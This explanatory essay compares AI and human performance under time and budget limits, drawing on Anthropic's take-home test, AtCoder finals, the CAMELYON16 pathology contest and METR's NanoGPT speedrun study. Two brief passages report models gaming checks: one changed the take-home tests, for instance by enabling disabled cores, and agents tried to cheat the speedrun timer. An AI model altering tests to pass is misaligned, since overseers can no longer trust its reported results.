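Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test there. The new starting program ran in 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the original, according to notes that Anthropic (2026) later published with the test. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours because applicants had trouble finding four free hours, which delayed hiring by weeks.

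The shorter limit probably helped the models. People typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem before they improved anything. If reading took an hour under both limits, the change left applicants with one hour of productive work instead of three.

The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that the memory limit ruled out further progress. Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, and it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best two-hour human score.

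In that match, Opus 4.5 had Hume's hint, and the person had relied heavily on a Claude 4 model. An engineer working without AI would probably have done worse, so the result is more a comparison of Opus 4.5 with a person using an older Claude than of AI with people.

Hume then tested Opus 4.5 more rigorously in a scaffold that spends extra computation on a problem, and the model beat the human score within two hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) explains that the method runs several attempts in parallel and selects from them, so the total working time was longer than two hours.

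Hume looked for a new problem rather than ban AI tools. The first one Hume tried was based on a difficult optimisation from Hume's own work, but Opus 4.5 solved it when given a larger thinking budget. Hume suspected that the model had seen many similar problems in training. The replacement test uses puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first of these puzzles it was given, and Hume's colleagues could still outperform it. Unfamiliar problems therefore put humans ahead again, at least of that model, without a longer time limit.

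### What longer runs achieved

The table gives the cycle counts Anthropic published in January 2026. Lower counts are better, and all model runs started from the 18,532-cycle program.

| Participant | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, scaffold | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary coding tool | One casual session | 1,790 |
| Best human | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, scaffold | 2 hours | 1,579 |
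| Claude Sonnet 4.5, scaffold | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, scaffold | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved scaffold | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Best human | No limit | Undisclosed, but "substantially better" than 1,363 |

Opus 4.5 was still improving after two hours, but slowly. Another 9.5 hours saved 92 cycles, or about 6%, which is roughly 120 cycles per tenfold increase in time. At that rate, the original scaffold would have needed about five days to reach 1,363 cycles. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they suggest that much of the last gain came from the improved scaffold.

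After many hours, Opus 4's count was 2,164, just above the minimum of 2,048 for a program that makes every read. It probably never found a good way to avoid reads, and this may have limited it more than time did.

Anthropic's two accounts of the human record seem to disagree. The launch announcement for Opus 4.5 says that without a time limit the model "matched the best-ever human candidate", while the notes published with the test say the best human is far ahead. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic lifted the limit only for the model and compared its result with the best applicant's at two hours. That would fit the 1,790 cycles in the table, a result Anthropic also obtained with its ordinary coding tool.

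Nobody outside Anthropic can work out the crossing point, because the company hasn't published the record's cycle count or how long it took. For Opus 4.5 in its scaffold, it was somewhere beyond two hours, and could have been ten hours or several weeks.

### The best of a large, self-selected group

A record depends on how many people try to set it as well as on how good they are. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten people is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 better and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better.

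Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers with unlimited time would average 1,900 cycles, with a standard deviation of 200. Among 1,000 engineers, only about four would beat Opus 4.5's 1,363 cycles, and the best would reach about 1,250. The best of ten would reach about 1,590 and lose to the model. Two evaluators could therefore recruit from the same population, set the same time limit and report opposite winners because they tested different numbers of people.

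Real cycle counts can't fall below the chip's minimum, so they won't closely follow a normal distribution. The numbers are therefore rough, but the best result from a large group would still be far from typical.

The people who went past the limit also chose to do so, and Hume says many continued because they were enjoying themselves. Applicants who were stuck or bored were presumably more likely to stop, so those who continued were probably better at the task than applicants in general.

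Group size may also explain some of the difference between the two human records. The two-hour version was in use for only a few months, so its best score probably comes from far fewer than 1,000 people, while the unlimited record could come from any applicant since 2024. The comparison is therefore not a strict ranking reversal. Time is still probably the main cause, because the strongest unlimited entries contained compilers that hardly anyone could write in two hours.

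The best score from a large group is a sensible baseline for Anthropic, because the company wants to hire exceptional engineers and needs to know whether any of them can still beat its model. But the best score can't show whether a typical performance engineer would beat Opus 4.5 with unlimited time, and Anthropic hasn't published an average score that would show this.

### Whether the models of 2026 have passed the record

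Anthropic released the original test to the public in January 2026, with the slow starting program and no time limit. The investment firm Paradigm hosts a leaderboard for it that began as a community project, according to Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. Paradigm counts 667 players and 14,165 entries, about 21 per player. In February, the 1,158-cycle solution in *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* ranked 32nd.

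The leaderboard is a poor baseline for unaided people because players can use AI. A language model helped find some of the algebraic shortcuts in the 1,158-cycle solution, for example. Anthropic warned that every solution below 1,300 cycles it received on the first day was invalid, because it came from a language model that had changed the tests to make the problem easier. One such trick is to switch on processor cores that Anthropic had deliberately disabled. Paradigm makes such cheating harder by running each solution on its own copy of the simulator, with nine random inputs, and counting the worst result.

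Newer models have improved on Opus 4.5's cycle counts. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* (2026) describes a trial in March in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours, without a special scaffold. It later reached 1,347, then made no progress for about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 took over and quickly reached 1,280, then also stalled. The agent running GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped early despite instructions to continue, and the author had to tell it to keep going.

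Paradigm lists several later runs for reference:

| Model | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| GLM 5.2, iterative run | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

Fable 5's 999 cycles are 27% fewer than Opus 4.5's best published count of 1,363. Fable 5 may also have beaten the human record, but Anthropic describes that record as "substantially better" than 1,363, which could mean 1,200 cycles or 950. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* said in February that a solution under 1,000 cycles was possible, so Fable 5 may not have been the first to find one.

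Fable 5 may also have had an advantage over Opus 4.5. By the time of its run, people had published detailed explanations of how to avoid the memory reads and schedule the operations, and its training data may have included them. Paradigm cautions that each of its figures comes from a single run and may differ if the run is repeated. A fairer test of whether people still lead without a time limit would need a new problem of the same kind, with no published solutions.

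## Programming contests lasting from four hours to two weeks

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, writes a new problem for each of its heuristic contests, so contestants can't copy published solutions as they could for Anthropic's hiring test. In the ten-hour world final of 2025, OpenAI's system led for most of the contest but finished second to a human. OpenAI's system won the 2026 final by a wide margin, even though that contest lasted two days, which should have suited people better.

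### How a heuristic contest works

Each contest consists of one optimisation problem whose best possible answer cannot be found in practice. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a courier who must choose 50 of 1,000 food orders and plan a route past all their restaurants and customers. Shorter routes earn more points. Contestants write a program that has two seconds to find a route for each list of orders. They submit it, see its score and keep submitting better versions until the contest ends.

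AtCoder's short contests last about four hours and its long ones last one to two weeks. Each attracts around 1,000 people, including some who solve such problems for a living. A scoreboard ranks everyone during the contest. In long contests and world finals, AtCoder decides the final ranking by running each person's last submission on new inputs, so tuning a program to the original inputs gains little.

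AtCoder also converts each contestant's rank into a number called performance, usually between 0 and 3,500. The human average is about 1,250 in both short and long contests. Contestants are compared only with others in the same contest, so a program that would win a four-hour contest might have a mediocre performance in a two-week one, because everyone else had two weeks to improve theirs.

### The 2025 world final

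Twelve people and one OpenAI system spent ten hours on a single problem, which involved moving a robot across a grid in as few moves as possible. Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that AtCoder provided identical hardware and made everyone wait five minutes between submissions. That hardware probably only ran the contestants' programs, because OpenAI's model was comparable to o3, which needs far more computing power than a contest machine has.

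Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, won with 1.812 trillion points. That was 9.5% more than the 1.655 trillion that OpenAI's system scored, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

Accounts differ on when and how the AI lost the lead. A spectator on the programming forum Codeforces (2025) wrote that the AI was first for about seven hours, then the two competed for the lead until Dębiak took it. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the AI started strongly, briefly lost the lead, recovered and was defeated at the last moment. A later article from the same outlet reports that the AI lost its early lead midway. All three could be roughly right if the lead changed several times in the second half. None gives hourly scores, so it is unclear whether the AI had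 stopped improving or Dębiak had started to improve faster.

The live scoreboard put Dębiak's final lead over the AI at 5.5%, and tests on new inputs raised it to 9.5%, according to a post of his quoted in 3DTested's *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (2025). If his earlier programs also did relatively better on new inputs, he overtook the AI slightly earlier than the scoreboard showed.

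OpenAI's system still beat the other eleven finalists, so it would have been ahead at ten hours if the human baseline had been the average finalist. The ranking reversed only against the best of the twelve.

### Fatigue

Long contests tire people but not models. After the final, Dębiak wrote that he was "completely exhausted" and had slept about ten hours in three days (PC Gamer, *Humanity has prevailed (for now!)*, 2025). The final was only part of the reason. According to Heise, he had hardly slept during several competitions over those three days.

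He nevertheless took the lead for good in the last few hours, when he was presumably most tired. With more rest he might have taken it earlier, so the result probably understates what he could do in ten hours of normal work.

Spreading the work over several days reduces fatigue, but it widens the gap between elapsed time and active time. Many of AtCoder's long contests run for 240 hours. Someone with a full-time job who works on the problem for four hours a day would put in 40 hours, while an agent could use all 240. PaperBench avoided this difficulty by counting the hours people logged.

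### Short and long contests in ALE-Bench

The Japanese company Sakana AI built ALE-Bench with AtCoder from 40 past contests, so that AI systems could attempt the same problems and be ranked against the original contestants. Imajuku and colleagues let four models improve their programs for up to four hours per problem. All four performed better on average in short contests than in long ones. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, averaged 1,677 in short contests and 1,307 in long ones, and cost about $7 per problem.

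This gap was small before o4-mini started revising its work. Its first working programs averaged 866 in short contests and 808 in long ones. Four hours of revision added 811 points in short contests but only 499 in long ones.

Sakana AI's own system, ALE-Agent, shows a similar effect. Imajuku and colleagues tested three versions, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five of the short problems and five of the long ones. The second version added extra rounds of revision and advice on standard techniques. The third also wrote 30 variations of a promising program at a time and continued from the best one.

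| Version of ALE-Agent | Short contests | Long contests | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,121 | 1,213 | $8 |
| With advice and extra revision | 1,448 | 1,079 | $11 |
| With wide search as well | 2,285 | 1,474 | $100 |

The basic version did slightly better in the long contests than in the short ones, while the full version did much better in the short ones. The full version's worst short-contest performance, 1,965, was above its best long-contest performance, 1,740. Each figure comes from a single run on five problems, but such a consistent gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

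The full version wrote about 1,000 programs per problem. In four hours, a person might revise a program a dozen times at most, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025). Trying so many programs makes up for the system's weaker ideas when people have no time to develop better ones. Over two weeks, people do have that time, and the number of attempts matters less.

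However, the AI systems in ALE-Bench had at most four hours on every problem, while the long contests were open to people for 199 to 367 hours, or 50 to 90 times as long. That difference alone could explain much of the drop in performance.

Problems in short contests are also more likely to suit simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to an answer and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Language models are good at writing programs that use this method. All six problems on which o4-mini reached a performance of 2,000 came from short contests and suited simulated annealing.

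These agents placed better in the short format, but that isn't a ranking reversal. A proper test would give an agent and a group of people the same two weeks on the same problem.

### A win in four hours

ALE-Agent has also entered live contests, with AtCoder's permission. In 2025 it came 154th in one four-hour contest, AHC046, and 21st of more than 1,000 in the next. That December it won AHC058, another four-hour contest, ahead of 804 people. Sakana AI calls this the first known win by an AI agent in a major optimisation contest.

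Contestants in AHC058 had to plan production with machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. The problem's author had expected the problem to be hard for language models because a good plan seemed to require insight from experiments. But ALE-Agent found an unexpected form of simulated annealing that could rebuild large parts of a plan at once.

The agent submitted nothing for two hours, then went straight to first place. It briefly lost the lead to the eventual runner-up, the programmer yosupo, but regained it about two and a half hours into the contest and kept it. A score curve based on the scoreboard would put the agent at zero for the first half of the contest, even though it may already have had a good program. Scoreboards show only what contestants choose to submit, so they are an unreliable guide to who is ahead early on.

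The win cost about $1,300, including roughly $1,000 for 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, the same money would pay for about 11 hours of human work. The agent beat 804 people who had four hours each, but the contest didn't test whether the best of them would have won with 11 hours.

One win is also weak evidence of consistency. Sakana AI put ALE-Agent's rating across its contests at 2,592, equal to 66th place among active contestants. Even that may overstate its ability, because AtCoder's rating rewards a contestant's best results without penalising the worst. Imajuku and colleagues found that this inflates the ratings of AI systems, whose results vary widely between problems. For example, o4-mini was in the top 12% of contestants by rating but only the top 22% by average performance. After the win, Sakana AI's stated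 goals still included matching top experts on tasks of several days or more.

### The two-day heuristic final of 2026

OpenAI's system reached that goal in the 2026 heuristic final. The contest again had one problem, but contestants had two days to work on it and could not submit between 22:00 and 08:00, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026).

In the stage-lighting problem, contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different brightness levels in turn, changing the parts no more than 200 times. Ahn reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, for the Korean broadcaster SBS, that the AI finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score. A human had briefly led on the second day.

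The AI's sevenfold lead in points doesn't show how much more time people would need to match it. Dębiak guessed at least a few more days, but stressed that this was hard to predict, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Even then, people could do little more than draw level, because the AI's score was already near the maximum. A longer contest on this problem could therefore hardly produce a late human lead like the one in 2025.

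The organisers had chosen a problem that they expected to favour people. However, Dębiak, the 2025 champion, is not among the twelve finalists listed in AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026), although terry_u16, the second-best human that year, is.

The overnight break may have helped the AI. The contest page rules out submissions at night but doesn't mention other work, so an agent could have kept testing programs while people slept. Most finalists say in their profiles that they usually sleep six to ten hours. If the AI worked through the night, it had up to ten extra hours, though that seems unlikely to explain a lead that people might need days to close.

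The 2025 and 2026 heuristic finals had different problems, finalists and time limits, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time. But if people had kept the advantage they showed late in the 2025 final, the longer 2026 final should have helped them. The most likely reason it didn't is that OpenAI's system had improved a great deal in a year.

### The seven-hour algorithm final

The day after the heuristic final, OpenAI's system also won AtCoder's algorithm final, scoring 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) covers this result alongside the AI's second place in 2025, which came in a different kind of contest. The algorithm final lasted seven hours and had five problems with exact answers. A solution earned either all of a problem's points or none, so nobody could gain points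 by improving a program that already worked.

The scores therefore rose in steps. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists problems A to E at 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, which add up to the AI's 8,300. No human solved C or E, so the best human score must have come from A, B and D.

The Chinese programmer jiangly took the first lead in this contest by solving problem A before the AI did, according to Ahn. After two hours, no human had solved more than one problem, while the AI had solved A, B and C. It solved D after about three hours and E after nearly six, following five wrong answers. If the contest had ended after five hours, the AI would have had 5,800 points, still more than the best human had after seven.

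## Pathologists reading slides with and without a time limit

CAMELYON16, an older contest held in 2015 and 2016, tested algorithms and pathologists on finding breast cancer on microscope slides. Both sides could use extra hours to improve their work in the programming contests, but here only the pathologists could, because each algorithm gave one fixed set of answers. The algorithms did much better than pathologists who spent about a minute on each slide, but only about as well as a pathologist with no time limit, and only one person was tested that way.

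### The contest and the two human readings

When breast cancer spreads, it often reaches the sentinel lymph nodes first, because they are the first to receive fluid draining from the tumour. Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of these nodes, and the result guides treatment. Deposits of cancer at least 2 mm across, called macrometastases, are fairly easy to see, but micrometastases, which measure between 0.2 and 2 mm, are easy to miss.

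Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues (2017) published the results in JAMA as *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases*. The organisers collected slides from 399 patients at two Dutch hospitals. They gave 270 to the teams for developing algorithms and kept 129 for the test. Of the test slides, 22 contained macrometastases, 27 contained only micrometastases and 80 were free of cancer. The organisers established the correct answers using an antibody stain that makes tumour cells stand out. Neither the algorithms nor the pathologists had access to the stained slides. Twenty-three teams submitted 32 algorithms.

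Eleven pathologists read the test slides under a microscope with a two-hour limit that they could exceed without penalty. All of them finished the set, taking between 72 and 180 minutes. The median was 120 minutes, or about 56 seconds per slide.

Another pathologist worked without a limit and took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide. She also had more to do, because she used a computer to mark every metastasis she could find. She might have taken much less time if she had only judged whether each slide contained cancer.

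### What changed without the limit

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of cancerous slides a reader flags against the share of healthy slides the reader flags, as the level of suspicion needed to flag a slide falls. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that the reader rates a random cancerous slide as more suspicious than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

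| Reader | All slides | Macrometastases | Micrometastases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Top five algorithms, mean | 0.960 | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Pathologist without a limit | 0.966 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Best time-limited pathologist | 0.884 | 0.976 | 0.808 |
| Time-limited pathologists, mean | 0.810 | 0.964 | 0.685 |

The best algorithm outscored the average time-limited pathologist by 0.184, but outscored the pathologist with no time limit by only 0.028. With 129 slides, a difference of 0.028 could easily be due to chance. The top five algorithms, on average, led the time-limited pathologists by 0.150 and trailed the pathologist with no time limit by 0.006. This is not a clean ranking reversal, because the best algorithm still scored higher than the pathologist with no time limit and the top five averaged about the same.

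For lower-ranked algorithms, the choice of human baseline did change whether the algorithm or the human came out ahead. Fifteen of the 32 algorithms scored above the time-limited average, but only two scored above the unlimited pathologist. The fourth-place algorithm, for example, scored 0.940, which was better than the average for pathologists working for two hours but worse than the score of the one working for 30. However, several of the thirteen algorithms between the two baselines were only slightly above the time-limited average.

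Almost all of the human improvement came from micrometastases. The time-limited pathologists found 93% of the slides with macrometastases on average, but only 38% of those with micrometastases. The unlimited pathologist found every slide with macrometastases and 24 of the 27 with micrometastases. She wrongly flagged one of the 80 healthy slides, about the same rate as the time-limited pathologists.

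The best algorithm, from Harvard Medical School and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not have this problem with small deposits. It divided each slide into small squares at full magnification, estimated the probability of cancer in each square and combined the estimates into a score for the slide. A person with 56 seconds has to view most of the slide at lower magnification. The team's first entry had scored only 0.923. The main changes in its second entry were a step to standardise the slides' colours, which vary between laboratories, and more varied training images.

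The AUC may slightly favor the algorithms, because the pathologists rated their confidence on five levels while the algorithms could give any number between 0 and 1 and so rank doubtful slides more finely. For a reader who answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of cancerous slides found and the share of healthy slides cleared. For the time-limited pathologists that average is 0.807, almost exactly their actual AUC, so their intermediate ratings added very little. But the coarse scale can't explain why they did worse than the best algorithm. At each of the eleven pathologists' own false-alarm rates, the algorithm found more of the cancerous slides than that pathologist did.

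### How much of the difference is due to time

Only one pathologist worked without a time limit, so the effect of time cannot be separated from her skill. Ordinary variation between pathologists is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because her score is 3.3 standard deviations above the average of the eleven time-limited scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.047.

Skill could still explain a large part of the gap between the pathologist who had no time limit and the average of the group that had one. The best time-limited pathologist scored 0.884, nearly halfway from the group's average to the score achieved without a limit. If the pathologist without a limit was equally skilled, the extra time added only about 0.08. An average pathologist who gained the same amount would score about 0.89, still 0.10 below the best algorithm.

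The working conditions differed too. The pathologist with no time limit read digital images on a screen, as the algorithms did, and had more than two years' experience with them, while the others used glass slides. She also had to mark every metastasis, which may have made her search more thoroughly than she would have if she only had to judge whether a slide contained any. A better test would have the same pathologists read the slides both with and without a time limit, several weeks apart so that they forget their first answers.

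### Errors in later reviews

Later reviews often misreport the unlimited reading. Caldonazzi, Rizzo and colleagues (2023), in *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*, give its AUC as 0.943 and conclude that AI did not surpass pathologists who had no time limit. In the original study, 0.943 is the AUC for micrometastases alone, and the AUC for all slides is 0.966. Caldonazzi and colleagues compare the micrometastasis figure with all-slide AUCs of 0.994 for the best algorithm and 0.810 for pathologists with a time limit. For micrometastases, the best algorithm scored 0.997, so it led the unlimited reading by 0.054, about twice its lead on all slides.

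Other reviews describe the one pathologist who had no time limit as several, which makes one person's score sound like a finding about the profession. Pradipta, Tanei and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, refer to "pathologists without time constraints" and count twelve people in the timed exercise instead of eleven. Van Dooijeweert, van Diest and Ellis (2021), in *Grading of invasive breast carcinoma*, also use the plural, although van Diest was an author of the original study.

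The algorithm's lead also depends on which time-limited figure is used. *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* compares the best algorithm with the best time-limited pathologist, which gives a lead of 0.110. Using the time-limited pathologists' average instead gives 0.184. Anyone checking these numbers could misread them, because "WTC" means the pathologist without a time constraint in the accepted manuscript but the pathologists with one in the published article.

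### Which reading resembles practice

The organisers set the two-hour limit to imitate routine work, and chose it after trials with four other pathologists. They considered 30 hours for 129 slides infeasible in a hospital, but warned that two hours might not match the pace of work elsewhere.

A later clinical trial suggests the limit was realistic. Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, followed pathologists at University Medical Center Utrecht as they diagnosed real patients. Without AI, they took 6 minutes 4 seconds for an average of 7.5 slides, or about 49 seconds per slide. That is slightly faster than in CAMELYON16, but the Utrecht slides came in sets from the same patient, which probably makes each one quicker to read. The figure also comes from only 12 timed cases, 11 of them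 read by one pathologist.

CAMELYON16 was less realistic in other ways. Its pathologists saw one slide per patient, while hospitals examine several sections of each node. When a Dutch pathologist finds no cancer on the ordinary slides, the laboratory must also use the antibody stain. Pathologists who expect this second check can reasonably read the first slides faster. The 38% detection rate therefore doesn't mean that hospitals miss 62% of micrometastases.

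The time-limited result supports only the claim that the best algorithms found more small metastases than pathologists who read a single ordinary slide at a routine pace. A hospital deciding whether to buy such software needs this comparison because it reflects the time pathologists normally have. It doesn't show that pathologists can't see what the algorithms detect.

The organisers included one pathologist with no time limit to estimate the most that anyone could learn by eye from these slides, and her result is better evidence of that than the timed results. It suggests that by 2016 the best algorithms had roughly matched one careful expert. It doesn't show that hospitals could get the same accuracy by giving pathologists a little more time, since she took about 15 times as long per slide as the others.

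### Later comparisons at an ordinary pace

In the Utrecht trial, pathologists working without AI found 7 of 14 cases of micrometastasis on the ordinary slides. When the researchers later ran a commercial AI program on the same slides, it marked the cancer in all 14. The antibody stain had already revealed the seven cases that the pathologists missed.

Comparing the program's 14 out of 14 with the pathologists' 7 out of 14 makes the program look better than it was, because the pathologists' score comes from actual verdicts, while the program's shows only that it overlooked little. In the group where pathologists used it, the program marked about ten suspicious areas per slide, and many were harmless structures such as blood vessels. A pathologist could dismiss these easily, but the program alone could not have identified which patients were free of cancer.

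In *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA* (September 2026), Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues tested a program sold by DeepPath, whose staff took part in the study. Four experienced pathologists read 105 lymph-node slides from patients with breast, colon, lung or skin cancer in a simulated clinical workflow. Without AI, they averaged 90 seconds per slide and had an AUC of 0.83. On a set of 351 slides that included those 105, LYDIA alone had AUCs of 0.963 to 0.995, depending on the type of cancer.

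With its threshold set to catch 99% of cancerous slides, LYDIA correctly cleared 83% of the healthy breast slides. The pathologists missed far more cancer but raised somewhat fewer false alarms, catching 77% of cancerous slides and clearing 89% of healthy ones across all four cancers. LYDIA needed about three minutes of computing per slide, twice as long as the pathologists took, but ran unattended.

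The table puts the unaided human readings in order of speed.

| Human reading | Time per slide | Micrometastases found | Healthy slides wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht trial | 49 seconds | 50% | Not tested |
| CAMELYON16, time limit | 56 seconds | 38% | 1.5% |
| LYDIA study | 90 seconds | 78% | 10.8% |
| CAMELYON16, no limit | 14 minutes | 89% | 1.3% |

Each row has different readers, and only the two CAMELYON16 rows use the same slides, so the rows don't establish that people improve quickly between one and two minutes. The pathologists in the LYDIA study also flagged about seven times as many healthy slides as those in CAMELYON16. They were evidently more willing to call a slide cancerous, which raises the detection rate at any speed.

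CAMELYON16 left out slides whose only cancer was isolated tumour cells, clusters of at most 0.2 mm, because their clinical importance is disputed. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis* that no algorithm in the following year's contest classified more than 34.3% of such slides correctly. The best-performing version of their own model identified 78%. Pathologists also find these cells hard to see. Those in the LYDIA study found 40% of them, and those in Utrecht found none of seven cases on the ordinary slides without AI.

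Pathologists reading quickly can still outperform AI on some sets of slides. In *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, a small study from August 2026, two pathologists classified all 29 slides correctly without AI, so more time could not have raised their scores. One of them took a median of nine seconds per slide. The AI found all 19 slides with cancer but wrongly flagged four of the ten healthy ones, in each case because of spots covering less than 0.03% of the tissue.

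## Speeding up a training run with a budget in dollars instead of hours

CAMELYON16 and the programming contests showed who led at particular time limits, but not exactly where the lead would change. In July 2026, METR published a study designed to measure that point, with budgets in dollars. Six AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and METR compared their progress with an estimate of what people achieve for the same money. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human estimate at $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage.

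### The NanoGPT speedrun

The task comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contributors train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The clock stops when the model's validation loss, a measure of its error in predicting unseen text, falls to 3.28. Contributors can change almost everything else, including the model's design and the optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters during training.

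Each new record builds on the code of the last one. By April 2026, 38 contributors had set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half.

METR chose the speedrun because its goal is a single number, progress has been regular, and there is a long record of human work to compare with. If improvements came as rare breakthroughs after months of effort, both score curves would be much harder to measure. The contest's methods also matter outside it. According to an earlier METR note, developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, have adopted Muon, an optimiser invented in the speedrun.

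### The definition of the expenditure horizon

With s_A(x) and s_H(x) again as the agent's and the human's scores, and x now in dollars, METR defines the expenditure horizon as

sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}.

The braces contain every budget at which the agent does at least as well as the human, and "sup" (supremum) means the upper end of that set. If the curves cross several times, the horizon is the budget at the last crossing. An agent that never improves anything matches people only when both have spent nothing, so its horizon is $0.

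METR draws the human curve as a straight line on which every c dollars buys a 1% cut in training time. With the agent's score also in per cent, the two are level where

s_A(x) = x / c.

If c is $2,500, an agent that reaches a 1% gain for $400 and then stops improving has a horizon of $2,500, because people need to spend that much to reach the same gain.

### What a 1% gain costs in human work

METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them, and asked about six of those records in detail. The six took about 140 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement, or roughly 14 hours per 1%.

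METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours spent on every record from its code and the discussion around it. For the period since January 2025, Claude's estimates work out to 10 hours per 1%. But on the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times Claude's. Multiplying by 1.58 gives about 16 hours per 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounds this to $2,500.

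The estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, which by itself allows a cost of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. Individual records vary even more. One took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, costing 14 times as much per 1%. Over longer stretches the rate was surprisingly steady, even as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR therefore uses a straight line, but doubts that the rate would hold over a wider range.

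The $2,500 figure applies to the later part of the contest, when more of the ideas were new. Before the 19th record, a 1% gain cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly applying techniques that other researchers had already developed.

Most of what METR left out of its estimate would make human work more expensive. One contributor reported about 500 further hours of thinking and talking about ideas over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The estimate also excludes people who tried and failed to set a record. METR left out computing costs too, but these were only $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records. The true cost of a 1% gain is therefore more likely to be above $2,500 than below it, and a higher cost would lengthen the agents' horizons.

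### The agent runs

The agents started from the 78th record, set in March 2026, which trains the model in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 processors to try out ideas. METR kept the timer and the check on the model's quality in files that the agents couldn't edit, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

METR had first started agents from the 12th record, but it didn't count those runs as evidence because the models had already learned the improvements that came next. Opus 4.7, for instance, wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". When METR asked the models about records after the 78th, none showed any knowledge of those records. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train models on the speedrun itself.

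GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 finished about 1% faster than the starting record and had a horizon of $2,300. Opus 4.8 finished about 1.5% faster than the starting record and had the longest horizon.

Opus 4.8 made most of its gain in the first third of its budget. At $2,500 per 1%, people would get a 4% gain for $10,000, so the agent was well behind them by the end of the run.

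Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used their processors wastefully. It argues that cheaper experiments would hardly change the horizon, and the arithmetic supports this. People achieve a 1.5% gain for $3,750, so Opus 4.8 would have needed better ideas to reach a horizon above $3,750, even if it had made the same gain for nothing.

### Lucky runs and unusable improvements

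The agents' own scores overstated their progress because training times vary by chance and the best of many results is often partly luck, as with best-of-k on RE-Bench. Suppose, with invented numbers, that single-run training times have a standard deviation of 0.5% and an agent tests 100 useless changes eight times each. Each eight-run average would have a standard error of 0.5%/√8, or about 0.18%, and the best of the 100 averages would look about 0.44% faster than the starting code. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, and its real gain was only about 1%.

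METR therefore reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times, along with the three best versions from each $500 of spending. In the invented example, 40 runs would reduce the standard error to 0.08%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns.

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the project would accept. The maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas, but those account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves usable gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. At $2,500 per 1%, the horizons would be at most about $2,250 and $1,250.

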